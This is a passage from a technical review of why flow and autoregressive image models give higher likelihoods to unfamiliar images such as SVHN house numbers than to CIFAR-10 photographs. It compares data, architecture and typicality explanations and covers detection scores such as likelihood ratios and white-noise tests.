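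The calculation by Nalisnick and colleagues can't show this, because it treats pixels as uncorrelated and leaves out how each pixel's predicted shift depends on neighbouring pixels. In a constant-volume network, the coupling layers use the correlation between pixels through these shifts. The two-pixel model also accounts for Serrà and colleagues' single-colour images, whose neighbouring pixels are identical. These images have about 1.35 times the variance of CIFAR-10, and a pair of pixels with this variance and a correlation of 1 scores −0.71.

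Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation on real images by adding faint random noise to SVHN. The noise raised the average variance of a pixel value from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihoods of the noisy SVHN images fell below those of the CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues give the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 intensity levels. Noise of this size is hardly visible, but it makes neighbouring pixels differ in flat areas, where Glow multiplies small errors by large factors.

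Smooth inputs also receive high likelihoods in other settings. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that the most likely pictures under several diffusion models were blurry or looked like cartoons. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that smoothed recordings of brain activity also received high likelihoods.

### Training without simple images

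If the preference for simple images came only from the training data, it should weaken when those data contain no simple images. Lu and colleagues tested this by training some networks on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihoods, which were the most complex, and others on the single least likely image. At two points during training, they measured the correlation between these networks' rankings of the CIFAR-10 test images and the ranking by a network trained on the full set.

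| Training data | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% of images | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.13 |
| None (random starting weights) | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Both networks still assigned higher likelihoods to simple images after training on the complex 10%. This is consistent with the entropy explanation, since neighbouring pixels are correlated even in complex photographs, and smoother images are easier to predict from the same correlations. The single-image results are harder to attribute to the data. After training on one image, PixelCNN++ mostly lost the usual ranking and assigned higher likelihoods to test images that resembled the training image in colour and texture. Glow largely kept the ranking, which was already partly present before training, when its weights were random.

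## The view that the architecture is the cause

Glow's partial preference for simple images before training suggests that the network's design contributes to the inversion. In a 2020 study of flows, Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the likelihood of unfamiliar images depends less on maximum likelihood training than on the architecture's inductive biases, its tendencies toward some solutions over others that fit equally well. Their experiments cover flows with coupling layers, mainly RealNVP.

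### What maximum likelihood leaves open

A density that fully maximised the training likelihood would put all its probability on the training images and none on test images from the same source. Flows give training and test images similar likelihoods, so they are far from this optimum and must place probability on images outside the training set. The training objective doesn't determine which ones.

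Kirichenko and colleagues state this formally in their Proposition 1. Let p be a density with an upper limit, D a finite set of training images and D_OOD any finite set of other images. For any number c, there is a density p′ that equals p at every image in D and is at least c at every image in D_OOD. Both densities therefore have the same training likelihood, whatever the value of c.

The proof moves probability from one place to another. It starts with a small ball around each training image. Because p has an upper limit, the probability P inside these balls shrinks to zero as their radius shrinks, so some radius makes P at most one half. The proof then puts balls with a total volume of 1/(2c) around the unfamiliar images and defines

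p′(x) = p(x) in the balls around the training images
p′(x) = 2c(1 − P) in the balls around the unfamiliar images
p′(x) = 0 everywhere else

The balls around the unfamiliar images contain probability 2c(1 − P) / (2c) = 1 − P, so the total is one. Their density is at least c because 1 − P is at least one half.

This density is zero at almost every held-out photograph, so a test set would expose it. A mixture like the one Theis and colleagues described avoids the problem. Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1% to one trained on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Compared with the CIFAR-10 network alone, the mixture needs at most 0.015 extra bits for any CIFAR-10 photograph. House numbers take at most 2.06 bits per dimension on average, fewer than the 2.389 that Nalisnick and colleagues measured under the CIFAR-10 network alone.

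Making images of house numbers less likely would also do little to improve the model's fit to its training data. Kamkari and colleagues describe inversion as high density in a region with too little volume to hold much probability, so lowering the density there would free almost no probability for the training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues compare two densities that a model could learn from a set of faces. One is high for all human faces, including slightly noisy or brighter copies of the training pictures. The other is high for every smooth, structured image, including house numbers, but not for noisy faces. If each density is uniform over a region containing the training faces, and the two regions have equal volume, both densities give the same training likelihood. They think flows learn the second density, although the first resembles a person's idea of the dataset.

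### Large scales need accurate predictions

Kirichenko and colleagues interpret the shift in a coupling layer as a prediction of the values that the layer changes, which researchers call the masked values. The layer subtracts its prediction from each masked value and multiplies the error by a factor k. Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of e. If the results go straight to the latent space, each masked value adds on average

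ln k − ½ k²e²

to the log-density, apart from a constant. The first term comes from the volume term and the second from the latent density. The sum is highest at k = 1/e, where it equals −ln e − ½, so a large factor pays only if the errors are small, as in the earlier one-pixel example. Halving the errors allows the layer to double k and gain ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per value, or about 1,065 nats for a layer that changes 1,536 values.

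Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so with a checkerboard mask a coupling layer can predict each masked pixel well from the copied pixels around it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this on a small RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST. It predicted the masked pixels closely on clothes and on MNIST digits, which were not in its training data. The scaling factors were largest in the background and in large patches of one colour, where a pixel almost certainly has the same colour as its neighbours.

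Channel masks have much the same effect, because after a squeeze, predicting one channel from another still means predicting a pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a larger RealNVP on 64 × 64 ImageNet images. Its first layers predicted the pixels of CelebA portraits about as accurately as those of ImageNet images, and the model assigned higher likelihoods to both CelebA and SVHN than to ImageNet.

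The latent values also keep the outlines of the image. When Kirichenko and colleagues arranged them in the shape of the original image and averaged them over 40 samples of dequantization noise, the edges of clothes and digits were clearly visible. They concluded that flows encode an image's appearance rather than its meaning. These pictures alone can't establish this, because information about the object could be spread over many latent values without forming a visible shape.

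### Information passed between layers

To see what a flow learns without neighbouring pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with horizontal masks. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top half using the bottom half, and so on. They trained a three-layer RealNVP with these masks on FashionMNIST and examined its predictions.

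The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and hardly seemed to change it. The second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits. A network trained only on clothes can't predict the top of a handwritten 7 from the bottom alone, so Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer uses it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with ordinary masks.

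An example with two values shows how this can work. Suppose the top value a and the bottom value b are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1.

| Step | Top value | Bottom value | Volume term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | 0 |
| Layer 1 adds the top value to the bottom one | a | a + b | 0 |
| Layer 2 subtracts the bottom value from the top one and multiplies by 10 | −10b | a + b | ln 10 |
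| Layer 3 adds a tenth of the top value to the bottom one | −10b | a | 0 |

The second layer predicts a with an error of only b, although the original bottom value contains no information about a. A single layer that multiplied b by 10 would produce the same two latent values, apart from their order and a sign, and the same volume term, so the density would be identical. Co-adaptation makes later predictions accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a higher total likelihood. In this example the likelihood is high if b is small, as it would be in an image with a plain lower half.

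### Changing the masks and adding bottlenecks

If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in RealNVP networks of the same size, with eight coupling layers and no squeezes. Horizontal masks prevent a layer from using most neighbouring pixels but still allow co-adaptation. A cycle mask also makes co-adaptation harder. It divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant. Information from a quadrant must therefore pass through the other three before it can affect that quadrant again.

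In separate experiments they kept the usual masks and added a bottleneck to the networks that predict the shift and scale. The bottleneck is a pair of fully connected layers that reduces the features to a short list of numbers and then expands them again. A narrow bottleneck keeps the network from copying its input to its output. They tried lists of 10, 50 and 100 numbers on FashionMNIST and 30, 80 and 150 on CelebA.

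| Version of RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits more likely | House numbers more likely |
| Horizontal mask | Digits more likely on average, but the ranking improves | House numbers more likely on average, but the ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | Clothes more likely on average | House numbers slightly more likely |
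| Bottleneck | Clothes more likely, most clearly with widths of 10 and 50 | House numbers slightly more likely |

These results are important evidence that the architecture is the cause, because the ranking changes while the images stay the same. With a bottleneck of 10, RealNVP could no longer predict the masked pixels of a digit accurately. Its middle layers predicted shapes that looked like clothes, so it had become more specific to its training data. On CelebA, however, none of the changes gave faces clearly higher likelihoods than house numbers.

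It is also unclear how much the bottlenecks damage the fit. Kirichenko and colleagues report that as the bottleneck narrows, the likelihood of FashionMNIST stays the same while MNIST's falls. But the likelihood axis of their histograms is marked from −3,000 to −750 for the ordinary network and from −12,000 to −3,000 for the narrow ones. If these are in nats, even −3,000 is 5.5 bits per dimension, compared with about 3 for a good flow on FashionMNIST. A reviewer of the paper asked whether the bottlenecks had also lowered the likelihood of the training data. If so, the experiment would compare a good density model that ranks the datasets wrongly with a poor one that ranks them correctly.

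### Training a flow to reject a dataset

The inversion could also mean that coupling flows are unable to tell the datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. The objective was

average of log p(x) over the familiar images − average of log p(x) over unfamiliar images with log p(x) > c

The limit c stops the network from lowering the likelihood of unfamiliar images indefinitely. For colour images, c is −100,000, or about 47 bits per dimension.

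The method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair was the familiar one. RealNVP therefore has the capacity to distinguish them. But a network trained to reject CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10, and one trained to reject SVHN did the same with CelebA. The greyscale datasets gave similar results. Each network had learned to reject one specific dataset, not unfamiliar images in general.

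Training against a more varied set of outlier images generalizes better to other datasets. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for high likelihoods on images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures. The penalty raised the AUROC of the plain likelihood from 0.088 to 0.955 on SVHN, from 0.693 to 0.949 on LSUN, and from 0.517 to 0.849 on CIFAR-100. Models with coupling layers therefore don't inevitably assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, but preventing it this way requires information that the familiar images don't contain.

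### Low-level features shared by natural images

Schirrmeister and colleagues reached a similar view of the cause independently of Kirichenko and colleagues. They propose that convolutional networks trained on any set of natural images learn much the same relations between nearby pixels, and that these relations account for most of the likelihood. Images of house numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a network trained on either dataset should give the house numbers higher likelihoods.

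Schirrmeister and colleagues scored images without a neural network. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. These differences cluster around zero in SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images, most tightly in SVHN. They then estimated how common each difference is and added up the log-probabilities over an image. The sum isn't a proper likelihood, because the blocks overlap, but it ranked images much as Glow did.

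They then trained a small Glow that cuts each image into sixteen separate patches of 8 × 8 pixels. It can't learn how the patches fit together, yet its ranking was even closer to the full network's.

Another experiment used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases give its position. Together, the amplitudes determine how strongly pixels a given distance apart are correlated, on average over the image. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood followed that of the image that supplied the amplitudes.

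| Likelihood under Glow compared with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Sum of the pixel-difference scores | Above 0.83 |
| Likelihood under Glow for separate 8 × 8 patches | Above 0.95 |
| Likelihood under Glow trained on another colour dataset | Above 0.96 |
| For mixed images, likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes | Above 0.8 |
| For mixed images, likelihood of the image that supplied the phases | Below 0.05 |

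A network trained on Tiny Images encoded CIFAR-10 almost as well as one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at 3.41 bits per dimension against 3.40. Removing the CIFAR-10 photographs from Tiny Images made no substantial difference. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the network trained on Tiny Images used 2.34 bits per dimension and one trained on SVHN used 2.07, a difference of about 830 bits per image.

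*Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) supports the emphasis on local features with flows that transform the image continuously instead of in coupling layers. Test photographs kept nearly the same likelihood after large patches were shuffled, although the pictures no longer made sense. These flows also gave AUROCs of 0.05 to 0.07 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the likelihood ranking can be inverted without coupling layers.

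Most of these results show which features affect the likelihood, but not whether the architecture or the data is responsible, because any good model of photographs has to learn that neighbouring pixels are alike. Schirrmeister and colleagues' clearest test of the architecture was a fully connected Glow, which gave clothes higher likelihoods than digits but fitted the clothes much worse than a standard Glow.

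### Comparing a specific model with a general one

If all natural images share the same low-level features, comparing two networks should cancel their effect. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one network on Tiny Images to act as the general model and then trained a copy further on the familiar dataset. Their score is

log p_in(x) − log p_g(x)

where p_in is the specific model and p_g the general one. A low score means that the image is unfamiliar. The formula resembles the correction of Serrà and colleagues, with a trained network in place of the compressor. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

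| Specific model | General model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | None | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| Glow | PNG | 0.754 | 0.573 | 0.836 |
| Glow | Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Glow | PixelCNN++ | 0.166 | 0.534 | 0.168 |
| PixelCNN++ | None | 0.126 | 0.517 | 0.748 |
| PixelCNN++ | PNG | 0.823 | 0.571 | 0.876 |
| PixelCNN++ | Glow | 0.948 | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++ | 0.944 | 0.635 | 0.929 |

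The plain likelihood already worked well for Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.983. Using a general Glow in the ratio raised this to 1.000, while using PNG lowered it to 0.744.

The fourth row is direct evidence that architecture matters. The general Glow and the general PixelCNN++ learned from the same images, but pairing the specific Glow with the general PixelCNN++ instead of the general Glow reduced the AUROC on SVHN from 0.939 to 0.166. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ needs far fewer bits than Glow for CIFAR photographs but saves less on house numbers, so subtracting its likelihood makes the photographs look unfamiliar. Matching the architectures is safe but not always necessary, since a specific PixelCNN++ works about as well with a general Glow as with a general PixelCNN++.

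### What the networks learn about objects

A reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues objected strongly to its conclusion that flows represent appearance and not meaning. The reviewer pointed out that the paper's flows generate recognisable faces and clothes, which a network that had learned only local correlations couldn't do. The reviewer suggested that an image's meaning might take 20 bits to encode and its pixel values 20,000. A 0.1% difference in the pixel statistics would then be enough to hide any signal from the object.

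One of Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments supports the reviewer. They took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, passed an image through it, replaced the latent values for a 10 × 10 square in the centre with random ones, and ran the network backwards. The output had a face in the square, even when the rest of the picture was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the final version of the paper, they acknowledge that flows often produce samples with the right kind of content and leave the reason to future work.

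Glow's last level also contains information about objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much each of its three levels contributes to the log-likelihood. The first level had an AUROC of 0.070 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, even lower than that of the full likelihood. The last level, which produces a quarter of the latent values, had an AUROC of 0.929. When they swapped the last-level latent values of two images, the objects in the images were swapped too. The earlier levels contribute much more to the likelihood, so they determine the total.

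The reviewer also objected that Kirichenko and colleagues drew conclusions about whole flows from the first two or three layers, even though later layers seemed to perform more complex operations over longer distances. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the experiments were well thought out, but the conclusions needed clearer limits.

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) measured how much distant pixels contribute by comparing an ordinary PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel from only 24 nearby ones. Both models use the mixture of logistic distributions from PixelCNN++. In the table, KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and the figures are bits per dimension.

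| Trained on | Tested on | Full network | Local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Using distant pixels saves about 400 bits on a CIFAR-10 photograph and none on a house number. What the network learns from them is specific to the training data, as a detector would need. But the local network encodes a house number in about 3,440 fewer bits than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Saving 400 bits on the photograph only reduces this difference to about 3,040 bits, so the house number still gets the higher likelihood.

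### Smooth images and local predictions

Predicting pixels from their neighbours helps a network only if neighbouring pixels are alike. Defenders of the data explanation can therefore accept everything Kirichenko and colleagues found about coupling layers and still attribute the inversion to the smoothness of house-number images. The close relation between likelihood and PNG file size supports them. A reviewer of Kirichenko and colleagues' work compared PNG to a rudimentary flow because it also predicts pixels from their neighbours and stores the errors.

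A network can also learn local structure without a design that favours it. *From Core to Detail* (2026) trained flows on CelebA after shuffling the pixels of every face in the same random way, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer side by side. With the pixels back in place, the flows' features matched an ordinary network's as closely as two ordinary networks' features match each other. The flows had no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, so they must have learned local features such as eyes and mouths largely from the data. The experiment didn't test likelihoods on unfamiliar images.

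The two explanations address different parts of the entropy decomposition. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem treat the architecture view as an account of poor model fit that complements their own explanation. The low entropy of house numbers is a property of the data, while the network affects how many extra bits a CIFAR-10 model needs to encode them. On the earlier rough figures, these extra bits amount to less than a quarter of the entropy difference. The architecture view explains why so few are needed, since rules for predicting nearby pixels in animals and vehicles also work on house numbers. Bottlenecks and cycle masks make those rules harder to use on unfamiliar images.

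The opposite experiment, in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, keeps the network fixed and changes the images. Kim and Yoon (2026) added random noise to SVHN and scored it with Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, which is about 2.6 levels on the 0–255 scale if the noise was added to intensities scaled from 0 to 1.

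Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7 intensity levels to the house numbers would reverse the average ranking under any architecture. Such noise has an entropy of log₂(4.13σ) bits per value, where σ is its standard deviation in levels, which gives 3.48 bits for 2.7 levels. Adding independent noise to an image can't produce a distribution with less entropy than the noise, so no density model could encode the noisy house numbers in fewer than 3.48 bits per value on average. This is slightly more than the 3.464 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow uses for CIFAR-10 photographs. Lu and colleagues, however, reversed the ranking with noise of only about 1.6 levels, which has an entropy of 2.7 bits. That noise alone doesn't force a reversal, so Glow's narrow predictions in flat areas probably contributed.

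## The view that density is the wrong score

Some researchers attribute the high densities of house numbers to the data or the architecture. Others question the assumption behind Bishop's rule, that a familiar image should have a high density. If this assumption is wrong, a network can rank house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs without having learned anything incorrectly.

### The typical set

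The most probable outcome of a long random process can almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Each sequence with exactly 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion of them, so exactly 10 tails come up in about 13% of trials. A run of 100 heads would be a good reason to suspect that a different coin was used, even though no other sequence is more probable.

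In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly every sample. Glow, for example, uses a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions for its latent values. The log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, and the squared distance of a random sample averages 3,072. The log-density at the centre is therefore about 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, higher than at a typical sample. In practice, samples never fall near the centre, because their distance from it averages about 55.4, the square root of 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

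The reason is that the volume of a thin shell around the centre grows with the 3,071st power of its radius. Moving from a radius of 50 to 55.4 lowers the density by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 124, but the volume increases by an even larger factor, so the outer shell contains about 16 trillion times as much probability as an inner shell of the same thickness.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the typical set. A sequence of N independent samples from a distribution p belongs to it if

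|−(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H(p)| ≤ ε

where H(p) is the entropy and ε is a small constant. The average code length of the samples must therefore be close to the entropy, neither much longer nor much shorter. For a single sample from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that this explains the behaviour of deep generative models. House numbers and plain images would then be like the run of 100 heads. They would have a high density but lie outside the typical set, so the network would never generate them.

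### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test for batches of M images. The test first averages −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy. It then draws 50 random batches of M images from held-out familiar data, measures how far each batch's average is from the estimate, and sets the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within. A new batch fails if its average is further than this from the estimate in either direction, so the test can reject both random noise and photos of house numbers.

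The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged as unfamiliar.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
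| FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |

Larger batches help because averaging M likelihoods divides their spread by the square root of M. If the likelihoods of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs peak about 2.3 standard deviations apart, their averages over ten images peak about 7 standard deviations apart. But batches are useful only if all the images come from the same source, and a classifier often has to handle a single unfamiliar image.

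The test fails when two datasets have nearly the same average likelihood. With a Gated PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches, even in batches of 25 images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood for CIFAR-10 was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and keep the faces.

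For single images, the score is the distance between an image's negative log-likelihood and the training average. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found that for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 0.860 on SVHN, far better than the plain likelihood's, but only 0.368 on CelebA. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that the AUROC can fall below 0.5 when the likelihoods of unfamiliar images cluster more tightly around the average than those of familiar images. Suppose three familiar photographs have negative log-likelihoods of 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4 bits per dimension, and two unfamiliar faces have 3.3 and 3.5. The photographs average 3.4, so both faces are closer to that average than two of the three photographs are, and the AUROC is 0.33.

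### Whether image models have a typical shell

Glow does not map house-number images (SVHN) near the centre of its latent distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a test, based on an idea from Choi and colleagues, that measures how far the latent values are from the centre. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, this test flagged only 35% of the 25-image SVHN batches, while the test based on the full likelihood flagged all of them. When Glow was trained on FashionMNIST, the distance test flagged no MNIST batches. This fits the earlier finding that the higher likelihoods of house numbers come from the volume term, not the latent density. The normal distribution is therefore only an analogy for what happens in pixel space.

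Photographs also vary far more in likelihood than samples from a normal distribution. In 3,072 dimensions, the log-density of a standard normal sample has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, or 0.018 bits per dimension. If the average gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN corresponds to 2.3 standard deviations, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.47 bits per dimension. That would be about 25 times the figure for the normal distribution, so much of CIFAR-10 would lie outside any thin shell.

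Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) raise a related theoretical objection in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The only proofs they know of that single samples concentrate in this way cover log-concave distributions, such as the normal distribution, and certain random sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout, and photographs fit neither description. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) go further. They reject typicality as an explanation and attribute the failures to estimation error.

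The test also departs from the theory in how it estimates entropy. A model's typical set depends on the entropy of its own samples, but Nalisnick and colleagues got better results by averaging over training images. When they used generated samples instead, the detection rate for ten-image notMNIST batches fell from 69% to zero. Kamkari and colleagues later found that flows usually give their own samples lower likelihoods than real photographs. Many training photographs may therefore have likelihoods too high for the model's typical set, as the house numbers do. The test compares new images with familiar ones, so it doesn't depend on the model having the kind of typical set the theory describes.

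### Testing the prediction errors

Wang and colleagues looked for a property that familiar images should have and that is less demanding than typicality. If an autoregressive network predicts familiar images well, its errors on them should contain no pattern. They subtract the network's predicted mean from each colour value and divide the error by its usual standard deviation. If the predictions for a familiar image are perfect, the resulting 3,072 numbers are white noise, meaning they have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

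To detect remaining correlations, the program computes the Box–Pierce statistic

Q = d · Σ ρ_l²

where d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between errors that lie l places apart in the sequence. Wang and colleagues include only distances that correspond to vertical steps in the image. A large Q marks the image as unfamiliar. The calculation uses only the means of the predictions, so errors in the predicted widths, which can change the likelihood a great deal, matter less.

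The white-noise test can detect patterns that a typicality test misses. Suppose the errors for an unfamiliar image alternate between two values whose squares add up to 2. The squared errors average 1, as they would in a typical sample from a standard normal distribution, so the image passes a test of their total size. The white-noise test detects the pattern because errors two places apart are perfectly correlated.

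The table compares AUROCs for PixelCNN++ and a multivariate normal distribution fitted directly to pixel values. The two-sided score treats an image as unfamiliar if its likelihood is far from the middle of the range for familiar images.

| Model | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
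| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| PixelCNN++ | CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Normal distribution | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Normal distribution | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues infer that failing the likelihood test does not prove that a network is badly calibrated, meaning that its density differs from the true one. PixelCNN++ must contain information that distinguishes house numbers from photographs, because a different score computed from the same network separates them. The likelihood test also fails under the normal distribution, so the failure requires neither convolutions nor deep networks.

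The inference has limits. The white-noise test checks average predictions, and a network could get those averages right while its density is wrong. The success of the normal distribution also shows that simple correlations between pixels are enough to separate these datasets. When Wang and colleagues tested PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, the white-noise test's AUROC was only 0.58.

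In another experiment, they trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of images, so that they could check the density. They then trained PixelCNN++ on 80,000 of its samples. They made unfamiliar images by setting half of the autoencoder's latent values to zero, which moves the latent values towards the centre of their distribution. These images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples under the autoencoder, and PixelCNN++ correctly gave them higher likelihoods too. An energy-based model, which learns a density without making it add up to one, separated the two sets much less clearly. So a model that gives unfamiliar images low likelihoods isn't always more accurate. However, the autoencoder gives only a lower bound on its likelihood, and the experiment doesn't show that the true density of CIFAR-10 is also higher for images of house numbers.

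### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, the lead developer of RealNVP, raised a more general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). They start from a principle of invariance, which says that with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same result for an object however a computer represents it, as long as the representation is continuous and loses no information. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, because changing the file format of a cat picture doesn't change what it shows. Density depends on the representation, because a change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches space there.

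Suppose one laboratory records a measurement x that lies between 0 and 1 and has the density 2x, so 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. A second laboratory records x² instead, and a third records x⁴. Each can recover the others' numbers exactly.

| Recorded quantity | Density where x = 0.9 | Density where x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 0.62 | 50 |

Bishop's rule rejects the small value in the first laboratory and the large one in the third. In the second, the density is 1 everywhere, so neither density nor typicality can identify any value as unusual. In all three, a measurement has the same chance of falling between two given physical limits.

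Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of variables can produce any ranking. Choose a score s(x) that varies continuously and never falls below some positive number. Leave every coordinate of x unchanged except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

z_D = ∫ p(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x_1, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

where the integral runs from 0 to x_D. The new coordinate stretches the space by p(x)/s(x), so the density becomes p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). Someone who wanted house numbers to have a lower density than photographs, or a higher one, could therefore obtain either result from the same perfect model.

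Requiring the data to follow a standard normal distribution after the change does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, some invertible functions swap the densities of any two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. One such function rotates a small region until the two points have swapped places.

### Whether pixel coordinates are arbitrary

A natural reply is that researchers don't choose coordinates to mislead a detector. They compare CIFAR-10 with SVHN in the same pixel coordinates, and they could agree to measure volume in pixel space. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the peaks of a density stay in place under a change of variables if the measure of volume changes along with the coordinates. The result is about network parameters, but the same mathematics applies to images.

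Using a single measure of volume makes the ranking consistent, but that is no reason to think the ranking reflects familiarity. Le Lan and Dinh point out that pixel values depend on cameras, image processing and resizing, which engineers choose for purposes other than measuring familiarity.

Even switching between ordinary colour formats can change likelihoods substantially. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how the likelihoods of 20 CIFAR-10 photographs would change if their red, green and blue values were converted to hue, saturation and brightness. The changes ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The likelihood of one photograph relative to another can therefore shift by up to 1.58 bits per dimension, more than the average gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow. The calculation didn't include SVHN's house numbers, so it doesn't show whether they would still get higher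 likelihoods than CIFAR-10 in the other format.

The argument applies less directly to PixelCNN++, which assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values. Renaming each possible image leaves its probability unchanged, so the choice of coordinates can't explain the model's AUROC of only 0.16 on SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit, but argue that a similar problem arises from how finely a format divides the possibilities. In a simplified version of their example, one pixel in 1,001 is pure white, and the others are divided evenly among 1,000 nearly black shades. White and each nearly black shade then have the same probability, 1/1,001, although most people would pick out the white pixels as unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that learns the frequency of each breed makes every dog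 look 100 times less familiar than any cat.

A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem because a change of variables divides both by the same factor. Schirrmeister and colleagues use such a ratio to compare a Glow trained on a specific set of images with one trained on general images. The user still has to choose the general model, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar images look like.

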